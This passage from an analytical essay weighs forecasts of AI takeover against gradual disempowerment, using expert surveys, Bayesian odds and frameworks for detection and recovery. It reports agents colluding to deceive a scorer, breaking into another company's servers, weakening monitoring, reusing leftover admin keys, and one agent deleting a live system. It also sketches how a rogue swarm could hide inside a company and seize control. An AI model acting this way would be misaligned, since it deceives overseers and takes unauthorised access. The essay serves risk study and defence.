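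Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". He objected that people can invent any number of science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality. Amodei's essay does leave out most of those steps. It doesn't explain how the swarm would keep its devices once people started removing it, or what it would run on, which is the problem behind Rob T. Lee's argument about computing costs. Sabin adds that the agents in July had their safety filters switched off for a test, which makes them a poor guide to ordinary products.

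Others in the article were less sceptical. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage". Jack Nelson, the chief information security officer at Ivanti, said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making good-enough decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. Sabin also mentions a worm that researchers at the firm Calif built with help from AI models. It could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything. The internet's variety gives less protection against a worm like this because so many people use the same application.

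But a swarm must make fewer mistakes to keep control of its devices than to cause damage. Suppose it holds a million devices, makes one decision a day for each, and makes a noticeable mistake once in every 10,000 decisions. Defenders would then get about 100 new leads every day. This would matter little in an attack meant only to cause damage, because the damage would be done before anyone responded, but it would make the devices hard to keep. So even if Madduluri and Nelson are right about damage, a persistent takeover may not be much more likely.

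Amodei's forecast will also be hard to score. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on what developers and societies choose to do. If no such botnet has appeared by September 2027, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it. It would be easier to check whether any model had the necessary capability by then, which is what he actually predicted.

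### How far the Hugging Face attack went towards takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the attack, wrote in a personal post that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The takeover she had in mind begins with agents taking control of the AI company itself.

In the earlier cases, a single agent might edit the tests its program had to pass, or open an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together to deceive the scorer, on projects that lasted longer than any one agent. Cotra had expected a few separate escapes and was surprised by the scale. She was also surprised that agents rarely benefited from others' work without contributing, and that many were keen to help even when doing so didn't benefit their own tasks.

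Cotra thinks agents could try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment going inside an AI company if there is another jump of this size in their number, cooperation, and deceptiveness, and in the ambition and time horizon of their goals. She expected frontier agents to be capable of such a deployment within about six months, by the end of February 2027.

She considers it plausible that events could then escalate to a takeover. The swarm could recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the company's security and monitoring. As staff handed over more of their work, it could gain control of the company and the development of future AI. By then governments and militaries might depend fully on these systems, which would put hard power within the swarm's reach.

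This route avoids the main technical objection to Amodei's botnet. The company would keep supplying the hardware and electricity, so the swarm wouldn't need to run on stolen routers or keep control of thousands of machines against their owners' will. But it would need to stay hidden for a long time from the people best placed to find it, and to pass its aim on to new models the company was training for other purposes. The agents in July did neither. Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but she thinks they could easily have been sneakier if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer.

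Cotra's 50% expresses how large the change in behaviour seemed to someone who had read the evidence closely, so it deserves some weight. But it isn't a probability, and nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to a takeover. Much of the remaining distance is also different in kind, because the agents showed that they would cooperate, cheat and break into another company but never had to survive a serious attempt to remove them. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had weakened its monitoring, which resembles one step on Cotra's route, though the company said they did this while carrying out tasks and not to protect a hidden deployment.

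Christiano's scenario connects the two routes. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises it as follows. A rogue AI swarm gains control of the company that built it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Each copy would presumably have to use far less computing power than today's frontier models, so this version depends heavily on the intelligence explosion that Erdil doubts.

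### A forecast for November 2026

Most of these predictions are not yet due, but at least one related forecast is. *Rogue Replication Timeline* is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress. In this version, developers in early 2026 build the first AI that can replicate itself over the cloud without human oversight. About six months later, somebody releases the weights of a model that can do this. People launch copies, some carelessly and some on purpose, and by November 2026 about 100,000 rogue instances are running.

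The public record to early December 2026 contains nothing close to a self-replicating population of AI agents surviving on its own. Researchers have made models replicate from start to finish, but only in tests. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists real incidents in which agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' systems. Those incidents are different because a company launches and runs the agent, even when it does not know what the agent is doing.

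Still, the record could miss a lot. Disclosure can take months. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May 2026, and Willison (2026) still described the attack as undisclosed in September. Rogue instances like those in the scenario could also go unnoticed. About 70% of them are trying to earn money, and an agent that does so legally and pays its cloud bill looks like any other customer. Another 20% are engaged in cyberwarfare, and governments don't announce their cyberweapons.

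The definition of "rogue" is also very broad. It includes money-making agents that still follow instructions from the people who launched them, on the grounds that they operate beyond anyone's control. Many of these wouldn't usually count as rogue deployments, because somebody authorised them. A defender of the forecast could read the definition loosely enough to find rogue agents almost anywhere, while a strict reading might leave only the small minority that nobody directs.

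The scenario's predicted side effects are a fairer test than its predicted number of rogue AI systems, because a hidden population could escape a count. In the scenario, by November governments would have hastily assembled teams to hunt for these systems, the public would have briefly panicked about them, and the destructive 3%, or about 3,000 instances, would be attacking power grids, ports and water treatment plants. It is hard to see how all of this could have happened without leaving a public trace, so the forecast was almost certainly wrong about the date and the scale.

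That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the forecast number depends heavily on when growth starts. To get from one instance to 100,000 in four months, the population would have to double about once a week. At that rate, 100 unnoticed instances in November would become 100,000 in about ten weeks if nobody removed any. Anthropic's researchers expect a self-replicating small model to take days to double, so the assumed speed isn't absurd. The scenario's mistakes seem to be its assumptions that a wave would start soon after the first capable open model appeared and that people would be slow to stop it.

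### Whether people could undo it

Forecasters say much less about recovery. Amodei puts the damage from his botnet at hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be far above the $1.4 billion threshold for a bounded loss of control on Apollo Research's severity scale, but far short of a permanent catastrophe. Christiano fears something worse. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him in September as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In his November interview with Patel, Christiano said it would be hard for humanity to recover.

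Amodei and Christiano could both be right. Amodei was describing what a swarm might be able to do within a year, while Christiano had in mind AI systems much better than humans at almost everything. People might manage to clean up after the swarm but not after those systems.

The most relevant survey question, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, was whether operators could regain control of a rogue cyber AI. No respondent was highly confident that they could. About 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and 48% answered that it depended entirely on implementation. The last answer is probably the best one, because the question leaves open how capable the system is, where it runs and who owns the hardware.

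### What expert surveys measure

The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security professionals, including officials, military officers and technical experts, between April and July 2026. Their median best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was 2032. A third thought that within ten years AI would be operating outside human control and people would be unable to regain it. On cybersecurity, 88% thought AI would bring significant or transformational gains for defence, but 57% expected it to shift the balance towards attackers in the near term.

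DiMolfetta (2026) reports that dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Giving it a 10% chance is a much weaker belief than expecting it to happen. The Institute's overview gives the number of people who took part but not the number invited, so readers can't tell from the overview whether worried people were more likely to respond. Most respondents had done some work on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they don't represent national security staff in general.

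The best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had 2,778 participants. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to the audience of an event about AI risk at Harvard, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the question contained an extra word about "unimpeded" development, and more than two years of AI progress had passed. Any of these could explain part of the difference, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether opinion has shifted.

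Critics doubt that such numbers are worth much. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says she ignored an invitation to the survey, and suspects that the people who reply tend to be more junior or keener to be heard. Thomas Dietterich, another computer scientist, doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully. His criticism is more serious, because a larger or more representative sample wouldn't fix it. If experts haven't worked through how a takeover would happen, their average answer can show how worried they are, but it doesn't measure the risk.

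In a newer survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). A researcher could hold that view because of job losses or misuse, without expecting any system to escape control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) noted that experts had not reached a consensus on the probability of losing control, though they broadly agreed that systems existing at the time weren't capable of causing it.

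Neither the 2023 question nor the Institute's question about losing control separates an abrupt takeover from a gradual loss of influence. The 2023 question covers any route to permanent disempowerment, whether AI systems seize power in a week or people give it up over fifty years. The Institute's question sets a ten-year limit but doesn't specify how control would be lost. It also excludes any loss people could reverse, so a respondent who expected a swarm to capture millions of devices and defenders to win them back a month later would have to answer no.

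## Telling severed control from gradual or reversible loss of influence

An abrupt takeover and a slow loss of influence need different remedies, so surveys that merge them don't help anyone decide how to respond. People need to quickly cut off an AI system that has captured thousands of devices, but if they have spent twenty years handing decisions to AI, cutting it off could stop their hospitals and pensions. After a contained incident, a security patch and an apology may be enough.

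The Institute for Security and Technology distinguishes loss of control *of* AI from loss of control *to* AI, which roughly correspond to active and passive loss of control. The two can look alike early on because in both cases AI systems do more and people check less.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because these institutions need people. Citizens influence institutions deliberately when they vote or boycott a company, but also just by being needed, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

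In the United States, pay for human work has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. People can buy coffee because somebody pays them to work. If AI did that work more cheaply, the money would go elsewhere, and what ordinary people want would have less effect on what the economy produces. Total output could keep growing, so the usual statistics might show a boom.

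Governments need citizens too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues note that states that live on oil revenue have less reason to answer to their taxpayers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could be in a similar position. Police and soldiers can also check a government's power by refusing orders, and that check would disappear if machines replaced them.

People can gradually lose influence even if no AI system disobeys anyone. Companies that insist on human approval for every decision lose business to those that don't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, to make it harder for governments to intervene. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so fewer could do the work if AI had to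 stop.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable but have little say. In the worse one, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a loss of influence permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore it. Delegating a task doesn't meet that condition if people could still take it back.

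### Evidence for the gradual pathway

The best evidence concerns the early steps of a gradual loss of influence. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding that doctors who had used AI assistance in colonoscopies for 12 weeks had a 21% lower detection rate for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they lost the AI. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI safety and cybersecurity, and concluded that as agents prove useful, operators review their work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over authority they never meant to give.

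*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests how such habits could affect whole economies. Before AI agents compete with people directly, people working with AI assistants will probably compete with people working alone. If those with assistants win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from what people want even though a person is still involved in all of it.

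People can lose a skill without losing influence, though. A hospital whose doctors have become worse at spotting adenomas can retrain them and can still decide whether to use the AI. The evidence supports the claim that dependence grows with use. It gives much less support to the claim that institutions will stop serving people, and almost none to the claim that the change would be permanent.

### Whether people could take decisions back

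Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume society will be passive. They include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People who lose their jobs or autonomy tend to organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

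Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls how companies use AI. For disempowerment to be global, people would have to lose influence under all these systems. The expectation of very powerful AI could also cause upheaval long before the technology arrives, an effect Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

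Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They think that a government with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect, and that countries that kept people in charge would be at a competitive disadvantage. Jedlička fairly replies that they discuss conflict only in passing. But the machine-breakers are an awkward example for Jedlička, who admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. Workers kept some bargaining power after those defeats because factories still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need.

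So the disagreement is largely about timing. Resistance is most likely to work while employers and governments still depend on people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the subtle loss of control until they had already given up their authority. Nobody knows whether there is such a tipping point, or where it would be. On present evidence, Jedlička has the stronger argument about the next few years, when people will still have plenty of leverage, but history offers little guidance about a world in which nobody needs human labour.

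### How slow dependence could prepare an abrupt break

The two pathways could also combine. Growing reliance on AI is one way to reach the state of vulnerability that Stix and colleagues expect, in which some systems have or could get enough access to cause a loss of control. That reliance would also leave fewer people able to run things by hand and make switching the systems off more harmful.

Gruetzemacher treats entrenchment, meaning how deeply AI systems are embedded in infrastructure, as a separate dimension of an incident. A very capable system that has just escaped and is not yet entrenched still depends on hardware that people can identify, so for a short time they can stop it fairly easily. If the same system already runs the power grid, they may never get that chance. Gruetzemacher calls the slow loss of control through dependence "slow capture". It can happen without a hostile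 system, but it would leave people badly placed to deal with one.

Dependence might also arrive suddenly. In the mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*, human skill holds up until the AI's capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale, then collapses and recovers extremely slowly. Nobody has observed such a threshold in a real organisation, but the result is a reason not to assume that a gradual cause must have gradual effects.

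An early, failed takeover attempt could have the opposite effect by frightening people into keeping more decisions for themselves. The Hugging Face attack has already led to a lawsuit and calls for slower development, the kind of reaction Jedlička expects.

### Comparing a takeover, a gradual loss and an incident

Six questions help to separate the pathways. These are the answers to expect in a clear example of each:

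| | Severed control through device takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Contained incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the system's access? | Nobody, for most of the devices | The organisations that use it | Its operator, though the system went beyond the limits |
| Does it respond to a real stop order? | No, and other ways of stopping it fail too | Yes, but people are reluctant to give the order | Perhaps not, but ending the program works |
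| Does it return after removal? | Yes, without human help | Yes, because people switch it back on | Not once people have cancelled all its access |
| Where does it run? | On hardware that people can't find or can't reach | In known data centres, under contract | On known hardware |
| How fast does control change? | Hours to months | Years to decades | Hours to weeks |
| What does recovery cost? | Perhaps the shutdown of networks or power, if recovery is possible | Years of rebuilding skills and institutions, if recovery is possible | Repairs, lost work and delays |

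The most useful question for recognising a takeover is whether control can return to people. Speed is less useful, because an ordinary incident can also develop within hours. Severity doesn't separate a takeover from gradual disempowerment, since both could produce what Apollo Research calls a bounded loss of control. Authorisation separates the two in most cases, but a system could begin a takeover with access that people had given it. Authorised access can also lead to harm in ordinary incidents. In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, but it deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

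Real cases rarely fit one column perfectly. The Conficker worm looks like a takeover on several rows of the table, because nobody authorised it, it ran on machines worldwide, and cleaning them took years. But nobody was directing those machines after defenders seized its command channel, so it should count as a contained incident with a very slow cleanup.

The Hugging Face attack is closer to the contained column. OpenAI had authorised the agents to run but not to enter anyone else's servers, and the attack stopped when their programs ended and their access was gone. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board in early July, agents built another within days. OpenAI had launched these agents itself when it restarted its tests, so they had not returned on their own after being removed. The new board would have been far more alarming if the agents had restarted on hardware that OpenAI didn't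 control.

Finding the cause of an incident may take longer than finding the answers in the table. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Without knowing the cause, responders could still work out where the agents were running and whether they had stopped.

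For a third case, imagine a benefits office that has used AI to assess claims for ten years. Most of the experienced staff have left, and nobody remaining can process a complicated claim unaided. The office chose the system, knows where it runs and can turn it off in a minute. Every technical control works, but the office can't use any of them for long. If it turns the system off, thousands of people go unpaid, so the managers turn it back on by the end of the week.

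This is clearly gradual loss, but it isn't yet permanent. The government could hire and train new assessors, or borrow them from another region. If every region had made the same choice and the last people able to train assessors had retired, recovery might take a decade. The office would still obey the law and its ministers, so this case alone shows dependence on AI and only a small loss of human influence.

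### How much an observation should change the odds

Most warning signs could appear on more than one pathway, so what matters is how much more likely a sign is on one than on the others. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for an observation is its probability if a device takeover is under way, divided by its probability if one isn't. The second probability has to cover every other explanation, including gradual disempowerment and ordinary accidents.

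Suppose somebody starts with odds of 1 to 20 that a takeover is under way, a probability of just under 5%. All the numbers below are illustrative, and each row starts again from 1 to 20:

| Observation | Probability if a takeover is under way | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio | New odds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Organisations rely more on AI | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 1 to 19 |
| Unauthorised copies persist after people revoke their access | 40% | 1% | 40 | 2 to 1 |
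| A search finds nothing, and the system would be bad at hiding | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 1 to 95 |
| A search finds nothing, and the system would be good at hiding | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 1 to 21 |

Growing reliance on AI barely changes the probability of a takeover, because it would happen with or without one. It may still matter because it makes any failure harder to recover from, but it can't distinguish severed control from a gradual or reversible loss of influence. Unauthorised copies of an AI system that keep running after people revoke the copies' access raise the probability of a takeover from about 5% to 67%, because little else would produce them.

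The new odds depend heavily on the 1% in that row. A criminal gang might run copies of a stolen model and restart them whenever somebody shut them down, which would look much the same from outside as a takeover. If such explanations made the observation 4% likely without a takeover, the ratio would fall to 10 and the new odds would be only 1 to 2. Finding out whether a person is restarting the copies could therefore be more useful than finding another hundred of them.

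Repeated warnings can also mislead when they aren't independent. Two independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 40, would raise the odds from 1:20 to 80:1. But two alerts based on the same faulty log are one observation, and multiplying their ratios would count it twice.

The last two rows show why silence is weak evidence about a very capable system. If a clumsy system would probably give itself away, a thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence against a takeover. If a system would hide successfully nine times out of ten, the same search barely changes the odds. Even in the last row, silence makes a takeover slightly less likely. Treating it as evidence of a takeover would be a mistake, and would make the theory impossible to refute.

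A large model can't run without chips and electricity, so a full account of which chips are running and who is using them would be better evidence than a record of polite answers. Nobody has such an account for the whole world.

If the share of income that goes to human labour fell steadily for years while every AI system still stopped when its operator told it to, that would favour the gradual pathway over a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share had been stable for a century, which suggests that this part of their scenario had not got far by the time they wrote, though their figures don't cover the rapid progress since.

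### Published frameworks for spotting warning signs

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology adapted a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations
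- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

A scale from 0 to 5 then turns documented cases into a warning level. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research. At Level 5, control mechanisms have fundamentally failed and people are suffering widespread harm. The scale also marks a threshold above which people can restore systems to a safe state only by destructive means.

The Institute takes no position on the current level, and the Hugging Face attack shows why choosing one would be hard. The scale combines how bad the behaviour is with where it happens, and the attack would rate differently on each. It arguably involved three or more of the behaviours in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, which are all criteria for Level 4. But the criteria also include widespread incidents in deployed products, and this attack began in a company's internal test.

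Each of the seven behaviours is also weak evidence on its own, since the Institute found documented examples of all of them in existing systems. The threshold is more useful because it concerns what people can still undo. The Institute built the framework from four closed discussions, interviews and tabletop exercises. These methods are a reasonable way to choose what to watch, but they don't show that the levels predict anything.

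Bollinger and colleagues ask what people outside AI companies could observe. Their June 2026 framework covers an agent that escapes and gathers resources by itself, and one that an institution has deployed legitimately but that exceeds its intended role. They consider the second case more urgent because today's AI systems already have the abilities it requires. Unlike the first, it also resembles the early stages of gradual disempowerment.

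They rate 12 kinds of trace by how feasible it is to collect them and how much they would reveal. Conversations that users publish score high on both. Government procurement records are easy to obtain and moderately informative. Traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models would reveal more but is harder to monitor. Unexpected copying across different providers' hardware would also be highly informative, but outsiders could rarely see it unless regulators gave them access. Of the 12, this is the closest to the observation with a ratio of 40, so the evidence that would change the odds most is held mainly by cloud companies.

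Bollinger and colleagues state that nobody has validated their framework against real incidents, and that nobody can reliably detect a loss of control from public information while it is happening. Researchers could use the Hugging Face attack, which came a few weeks later, for at least a small test by checking whether any of the 12 traces were publicly visible before Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July.

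The third framework comes closest to a validated measure. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, gave 13 models 29 kinds of test. They combined the results into one score:

score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × ability to evade monitoring

The three factors are multiplied, so a model that scores near zero on any one of them gets a low overall score. For example, factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.11. The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. The most capable models did not always score highest. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini was more prone to failure because it was more likely to act against monitoring.

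Huang and colleagues then ran each model through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and an AI monitor missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. When the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation was 0.57. Training one model against its weaknesses reduced its failure rate from 32% to 25%, and warning the monitor about them reduced it further to 22%.

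This is predictive evidence, but only for simulations. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.95, and five of the models are from the Qwen family. The scenarios also combined the same kinds of behaviour that the score measures, so some agreement was likely. In several published examples, the instructions pushed the model towards the harmful objective, so the failure rate partly measures how readily a model goes along with a bad request.

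A high score would be a reason to assume worse odds before deploying a model, but it would not show that the model had escaped. A low score wouldn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which can happen even when models have no misaligned motive. The frameworks from the Institute and from Bollinger and colleagues are meant to detect events as they develop, but neither has a measured error rate, so nobody can yet replace the illustrative likelihood ratios with measured ones.

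### Testing whether people can still take control back

People can check whether control is reversible before a crisis. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes measuring what share of an organisation's actions AI systems start, and how often people override them. In software, for example, that would mean counting the repairs and access-rights changes that AI tools start. If the AI's share rises while people approve nearly everything, human review may have become a formality.

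A low override rate can also mean that the AI is usually right, so it needs to be compared with the AI's error rate. If an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers override it in 0.2%, they are catching at most a tenth of its mistakes. An organisation that doesn't know the error rate could add some known mistakes to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

The benefits office could run a more direct test by switching its system off for a week and measuring how many claims the staff complete. A single day would be too short, because workers could put off difficult cases until the system returned. *The enrichment paradox* suggests, based on a model, that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve most human skill. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but regular practice would maintain skills and show managers when those skills were fading.

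For an agent with access to many machines, the equivalent test is to revoke that access and check that its activity stops everywhere and doesn't resume. The Hugging Face case shows why both checks are necessary, as later agents regained administrator access with a key that earlier ones had left behind. A successful test is good evidence that people can stop a system that isn't resisting, but much weaker evidence that they can stop one that is pretending to obey, since that system would have a strong reason to pass.

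### What recovery would take

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework sorts serious incidents into three classes according to the response they justify:

- **Class 0:** measures that affect at most a single data centre, such as closer monitoring or isolating the system.
- **Class 1:** significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as dividing up networks or shutting down whole regions of cloud computing.
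- **Class 2:** emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. This could harm billions of people who would lose medical care, food or water.

The Hugging Face response would fit Class 0 because two companies dealt with the attack on their own systems. However, Gruetzemacher's framework is meant for far more serious events.

People must first stop the system from operating freely, then remove it, and only then reconnect what they disconnected. If they reconnect too early, any surviving copy can start again. But the longer they search for copies, the more damage the shutdown itself does. Gruetzemacher notes that the only sure method is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the equipment, and doubts that people would accept this unless the damage were already close to existential.

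Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of response only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would cause. The strength of the evidence should also matter. Suppose a Class 1 response costs $100 billion and would certainly prevent $500 billion of damage if a takeover were real. The response is worth using if the probability of a takeover is above 20%, so odds of 2 to 1 (about 67%) would justify it but odds of 1 to 20 (about 5%) would not. If the response works only half the time, the required probability rises to 40%.

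The framework works less well for gradual disempowerment, which Gruetzemacher classes as accidental and would manage with automatic circuit breakers. In the benefits office, no sudden failure occurs that would trip a breaker. Tripping one anyway would only stop the payments, and the staff would be no more able to process claims than before.

The most drastic options look poor even against a real takeover. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three ways to respond to a rogue AI that has spread around the world. One is a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics and power grids across a wide area. The others are shutting down the global internet and releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer concluded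 that none of these is reliable and all risk catastrophic harm to bystanders.

An electromagnetic pulse would destroy much of what people were trying to save, including equipment they would need for the recovery. Vermeer thinks shutting down the entire internet would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher thinks a partial shutdown could still disrupt the rogue system, though copies would probably keep spreading. An AI built to hunt that system might need to be just as unrestricted, so people could end up with a second system they couldn't control.

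Officials would also have to choose between these options while unsure what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response. The Institute for Security and Technology also ran two exercises and found a gap in understanding of what losing control of an AI system could involve.

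Gruetzemacher therefore puts more weight on preparation. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown control that no computer can override, and robots could stop working unless people regularly renewed their authorisation. Stocks of food and medicine would make a network shutdown less deadly, so leaders would be more willing to order one. That might also deter a system from attempting a takeover, because people would be less likely to hesitate before shutting the network down. Most of these measures would also help in an ordinary blackout or cyberattack, so governments could justify them without first agreeing on how likely a takeover is.
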